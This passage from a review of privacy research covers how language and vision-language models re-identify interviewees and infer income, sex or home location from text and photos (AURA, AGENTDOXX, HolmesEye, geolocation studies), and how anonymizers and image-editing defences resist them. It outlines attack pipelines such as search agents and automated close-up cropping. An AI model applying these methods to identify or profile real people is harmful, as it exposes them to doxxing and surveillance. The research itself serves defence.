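Unlike the ETH loop, AURA starts with a search agent that tries to identify the interviewee from the original transcript. A model then turns the evidence the agent used into extra attributes to hide, such as research area, software tools or publication history. AURA runs the ETH loop with this longer list, but only to find the passages that need to change. It blanks out those passages, writes four sets of replacements, and picks the set that leaks least, using utility to break ties.

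AURA contains the ETH loop, so its eight-attribute version serves as a control. When both used GPT-4.1 and the same list of eight attributes, attackers named an average of 10.7 people after AURA and 11 after the ETH loop. With the adaptive list, AURA's average fell to 3.3. It therefore seems that most of the extra privacy comes from the list, and that the new way of filling blanks helps utility.

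As with Alice's medical notes, details outside the eight attributes can stay in the text. The loop's attacker does not try to identify, for instance, the paper an author is describing. In one illustrative example, the loop changed a physicist's specialty to "a technical field" and the instruments to "data collection tools", but left a mention of a "dark matter signal". AURA's version had only a "proposed scientific signal". Users of the ETH method could add attributes to the list, but they would need to know which ones, and the details that identify one person may not help identify another.

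The choice of model also affects how many people the attackers can name. When Li and colleagues ran the eight-attribute version of AURA on two Qwen models instead of GPT-4.1, the attackers named only about six or seven people on average. The drop from changing the model was more than half as large as the drop from using the longer list with GPT-4.1.

The short prompt asked a model to remove sensitive information so that nobody could re-identify the interviewee, while keeping the insights. Two of the three attackers named just one more person after this single rewrite than after the loop, and the rewrite kept 87.0% of the utility, compared with 66.3% for the loop. The loop had a sizeable benefit only against GPT-5.4-mini, which named 12 people after the loop and 18 after the single rewrite. The short prompt had the advantage of mentioning re-identification, which the loop's instructions don't.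 The detailed prompt also aimed to prevent identification, but it told the model to keep everything else as intact as possible, and it protected far fewer people.

With only 53 transcripts, small differences mean little. Eleven successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 33%. A search agent had already de-anonymized all of the interviews, so the rates don't measure how often an agent could identify who wrote an ordinary post. AURA's designers also chose the utility measure and used the same attack instructions to build the adaptive lists as in the final test, which could favour their method. The results for the Qwen versions are partly reassuring, because they were about as good even though DeepSeek, which was not one of the final attackers, produced the lists.

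### What a mathematical guarantee costs

None of these rewriting methods can promise anything about a future attacker. Differential privacy can, by adding controlled randomness. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, called DP-MLM, a model replaces each word at random. For any two possible original words x and x′ and any replacement y, the probabilities must satisfy

P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′).

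A smaller ε limits how much a replacement can reveal about the original word. At the strictest setting, ε = 10, none of the three attackers named anyone, but utility was 0.0%. One passage became a string of unrelated words, including "compassion anderson hz vascular". At the loosest setting, ε = 140, the attackers named eight, ten and four people, slightly fewer than after the ETH loop. Utility rose to 59.3% but was still lower than the loop's.

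Even the strict setting gives a weak formal guarantee, because its bound is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and applies to each word separately. An interview has thousands of words, and the information they reveal can add up. The perfect privacy score is due more to the destruction of the text than to this guarantee.

### Interviews with known answers

Researchers who attack real anonymous interviews can rarely be sure they have found the right person. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, October 2026) avoided this problem by using 822 synthetic interviews. Wen and Li, who had both also worked on AURA, started from real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum for question-and-answer sessions. They collected facts from web pages those people had linked and had GPT-5.4-mini write an interview around each set of facts. They did not test the ETH loop, but their results show that entity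 masking does little against current search agents.

That test used 143 interviews, each of which at least one model had already identified. After Presidio masked names and other entities, at least one of 12 attackers still succeeded on 85.3% of them. The average attacker's success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a mention of someone's role alongside a project and a time period.

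Blocking web searches would not fully prevent models from identifying people. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, named between 15% and 28% of the 822 subjects without searching, from what they had learned in training. With search, the best models named about 48%. These rates would be lower for most people, because every subject had a public web presence and the interviews drew on it.

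Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones. This cut the attackers' average success rate on the 143 interviews to 34.2%, but several attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also lead an attacker to an innocent stranger. The ETH rewriter's rule against inventing information helps avoid this risk.

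Deleting the identifying passages worked almost as well. Wen and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model on records of successful attacks to mark the words that had revealed people's identities. Removing those words changed 2.64% of the characters and lowered the average attack success rate to 35.1%. Like AURA's adaptive list, this approach uses actual identification attempts to learn what to hide, and the trained model is small enough to run locally. So far, though, it has been tested only on interviews from the same synthetic collection that supplied its training examples.

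## Inferring personal details from photographs

Photographs can reveal personal details much as text does. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text, so anyone can show it a picture and ask about the person who posted it. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the SRI Lab's work on Reddit comments to Reddit pictures. In one example, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, recognised the logo of a football team, the Green Bay Packers, on a dormitory room wall and guessed that the student was from Wisconsin.

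### A test set of rooms, desks and kitchens

Older image datasets in this area mostly show people, often pedestrians, with labels such as sex, age and clothing. The lab wanted pictures in which objects reveal personal details about the poster instead, so it took images from Reddit forums on subjects such as interior design, desk setups, houseplants and coffee stations. The researchers labelled each image with the poster's sex, age, income, education, occupation, relationship status and place of residence, and with where the photo was taken.

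The researchers labelled each image from its contents alone, though they could search the web for anything they saw in it. They then checked each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted. Of the 554 remaining labels, only 54 came from images showing part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection.

The comments make these labels a little more trustworthy than those in the lab's text dataset, which were based on the same posts that the models read. But a label could also have been kept because the comments never mentioned the subject. As with the text dataset, the results only measure how often a model agrees with a careful human.

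### What seven models inferred

GPT-4V inferred 77.6% of the labels correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 81.1%. It did almost as well on images without people, scoring 76.4%. Google's Gemini-Pro scored 60.8%, and the five open models ranged from 53.3% to 66.4%, with CogAgent-VQA scoring highest. Some models had safeguards meant to make them refuse such questions, but they did not refuse reliably.

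| Attribute | Labels | Possible answers | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 2 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Home location | 77 | open | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Place of photo | 92 | open | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Education | 36 | 6 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | open | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Age | 82 | a range | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
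| Relationship status | 26 | 2 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
| Income | 82 | 5 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |

The 46.3% score on income is more than twice the 20% expected from picking one of the five brackets at random. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a guessing baseline, such as the score from always choosing the most common answer. Gemini-Pro's low scores are also hard to interpret, because it often replied that it could not infer sex when nobody was in the picture.

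The 94.5% result for sex should be interpreted cautiously. When no person is visible, a guess usually has to rely on how men and women tend to decorate a room or arrange a desk, which is the same problem as with the lipstick comment. The researchers' list of forums also included one for men's living spaces and one for women's, where the rooms may be unusually easy to tell apart.

In the main results, a location answer counts as correct if it names the right country, even when the label names a city. If answers must be as precise as the label, GPT-4V's accuracy falls from 87.0% to 58.4% on home location and from 79.3% to 34.8% on where the photo was taken. Its overall accuracy would then be about 66%.

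The lab never released the images, for the same ethical reasons that it withheld its Reddit comments. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the missing baseline or test a 2026 model on the same pictures.

### Enlarging the small print

In another of the paper's examples, a kitchen's appliances suggest that the photo was taken in the United States, and a visible document is too small for GPT-4V to read. The model identifies the document as potentially useful and gives coordinates for a close-up. The enlarged image shows a Colorado tax form, which narrows the location to one state.

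Tömekçe and colleagues automated this step. The model names three regions to view more closely, software crops an area covering 16% of the image around each, and the model answers again with the close-ups. This raised precise accuracy from 58.4% to 64.9% on home location and from 34.8% to 39.1% on the place of the photo. With so few labels, those gains amount to five more homes and four more places. Country-level accuracy barely changed, presumably because a model can often recognise a country without reading small text.

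The researchers spent about 40 hours labelling the dataset, or $1,400 at their institution's rate of $35 an hour. GPT-4V processed it in five minutes for $12, making it 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper. The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage somewhat, since the people also had to find the revealing pictures.

### Profiles from ten photos

People rarely post just one picture. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied what a model can learn about a person from several. The researchers recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who each chose ten photos that hinted at their personal details without showing them openly. The volunteers also reported their own answers for 12 attributes, including income, health, daily routine, personality type and tendency to lead, so the labels in the resulting dataset, PAPI, don't depend on what a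 labeller could infer.

The researchers' attack, HolmesEye, uses two kinds of model. A vision-language model describes each photo and then compares the photos in groups of three, because it handles larger groups less well. A language model combines these notes into a draft profile. If the draft is missing a detail, the language model sends back a question, such as which scenes might reveal the person's sex, and the vision-language model checks all ten photos again. The language model then produces the final profile.

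HolmesEye scored 90.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 79.7% for the same model with a single strong prompt. Fifty people who could use search engines averaged 75.5%. They took about eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took under three and a half minutes. With the single prompt, Claude's score rose from 62.2% with five photos to 79.7% with ten, and an eleventh photo added almost nothing.

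These percentages are average scores with partial credit, so they can't be compared with the lab's 77.6%. An income guess that was slightly off still earned points. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how close each guess was, including its own. Some volunteers replaced their photos with similar public images to protect their privacy. The improvement over the single prompt is more informative than the 90.5%, because both methods were tested on the same photos and scored the same way.

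Scores for inferring income depend heavily on the test. HolmesEye scored 93.6%, but in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used synthetic text with matching images, every model scored below 6. In the same test, adding images raised the average score on sex from 18.5 to 92.9. The lower score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the models often gave no usable answer when they had only the text.

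### Harmless details in combination

Details in a single photo can also reveal more together than they do separately. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, describe a picture containing a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they could narrow the possibilities to a few people, and a hospital's schedule might then reveal which of them is the patient.

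To measure this risk, the researchers sorted attributes into four levels. Level 1 covers unique identifiers, like a recognisable face or a passport number. Level 2 includes names and medical conditions, level 3 includes quasi-identifiers such as age and occupation, and level 4 covers mostly harmless context like a home's interior. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of attributes found at each level, the severity score starts from the weighted sum

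330c₁ + 30c₂ + 5c₃ + c₄,

which the researchers then rescale to between 0 and 1.

They applied the formula to 6,736 images and asked eight models to rate them. Without guidance, GPT-5.2's ratings were too low by 0.20 on average and Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.17. Both models recognised obvious dangers but tended to rate combinations of milder clues as nearly safe. Explaining the four levels in the prompt removed most of the bias. A model used to warn people before they post may be able to exploit a combination of clues that it doesn't flag as a risk.

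However, the "correct" ratings come from the formula, and nobody tried to identify the people in the pictures. The formula also weights attributes so that one from a higher level outweighs any number from lower levels. A photo with only level 3 and 4 details can therefore never score above 0.514, even if those details fit just one person.

### Locating ordinary photos in 2026

Location is easier to test properly because many photos come with coordinates. For *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. They had models list the visible clues and then narrow the location from country to street, using web searches. Gemini 3 Flash came within 1 km of the true location for 25.7% of the photos and within 25 km for 58.5%, at about 17 cents per photo. For GPT-5-mini,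 the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%.

Unlike the lab's test, this one includes photos that a human labeller might have given up on. It therefore gives a better idea of how often an ordinary outdoor picture reveals where it was taken, although that place may not be the photographer's home. Both models are fairly small, and larger ones would probably do better. Some kind of signage was among the clues in 69% of the photos that Gemini placed within 1 km. Vegetation and climate mostly helped identify the general region.

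### Editing the clues out

Tömekçe and colleagues suggested, but did not build, a defence modelled on the lab's text anonymizer, in which a vision-language model would identify the parts of a picture for an image editor to obscure. Other researchers have since built versions that hide a photo's location. *GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to the text method.

GeoEdit first lists the clues in a photo and estimates how much each contributes to the risk:

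risk of a clue = P(located, given all clues) − P(located, given all clues but this one).

It then plans changes to the riskiest clues, an image editor makes them, and an attacking model tries to locate both the old and new versions. An edit is kept only if it increases the attacker's error. Of 1,553 everyday photos, GPT-5.1 located 29.6% to within 1 km before this process and 2.6% after it. When a model simply wrote and carried out its own edits, the share was 18.3%. As with text, the attacker's feedback was important. Removing it reduced GPT-5.1's median error from about 3,650 km to 1,480 km, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

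The edited photos looked fairly natural. Two people compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. One preferred the edited and original versions about equally often, while the other preferred the original 60% of the time.

Removing a clue from a photograph often doesn't hide where it was taken. In one example from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model located a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, mainly from its Tiffany & Co. storefront. When the researchers removed the storefront, the model reached the same answer from the rest of the scene. When they instead added a plaque naming José Martí, it guessed Coral Gables, Florida. In tests on larger sets of photographs, covering the most revealing clue with a white patch lowered the city-level accuracy of OpenAI's o3 only from 28.6% to 25.4%, and Shi and colleagues found that painting clues out lowered GPT-5-mini's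 from 48.4% to 44.0%.

Planting false clues works much better. GeoShift, a defence by Shi and colleagues, picks a distant place with similar climate, terrain and buildings, and changes small details in the photo to match it. In a picture of a tall ship in San Diego, it swapped the American flag for an Australian one and changed the ship's name and the text on a sign. The attacker then guessed Sydney. GeoShift reduced GPT-5-mini's city-level accuracy to 9.1%. GeoCloak tries removing, replacing and adding a clue, and keeps whichever version moves o3's guess furthest. This lowered GPT-5's city-level accuracy from 32.2% to 9.5%, but GPT-5 still named the right country 83.4% of the time. The lab's text anonymizer also hid cities far better than countries.

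False clues have drawbacks that the text method avoids by forbidding the rewriter to invent anything. The edited photo misrepresents where it was taken, which may be fine for a holiday snapshot but not for a news picture or a flat listing. Attackers can also notice clues that don't fit together, and in 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the attacker had done so and rejected the false location. With three guesses, GPT-5-mini placed one in the right city for 27.1% of the protected photos.

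Another approach alters pixels across the image to confuse the model, leaving the objects as they are. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) proposes this as a defense against attribute inference in general. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a pixel-based tool called GeoShield protected location about as well as GeoEdit, but both human judges preferred the original photo every time. Critics also argue that file compression can destroy such changes. Compression did weaken GeoShield, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's median location error was still over 5,200 km, slightly more than with GeoEdit.

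There is much less evidence for attributes other than location. In *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) divide the work in a similar way to clean up image collections for training AI. A vision-language model flags private content, a language model writes the editing instructions, and an image editor carries them out. They measured whether faces and written text still matched the originals and how evenly a model's guesses about race were spread. They did not test whether a model could still infer someone's income or occupation from the furniture in a photo.

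The location defences also treat each photo separately, while much of HolmesEye's power comes from comparing several. Shi and colleagues point out that if a tool makes one photo of a street look as if it were taken in Sydney and the next in Lisbon, an attacker with both could notice the conflict and discard the false clues. They propose giving all photos from one place the same false location, but have not yet tested this.
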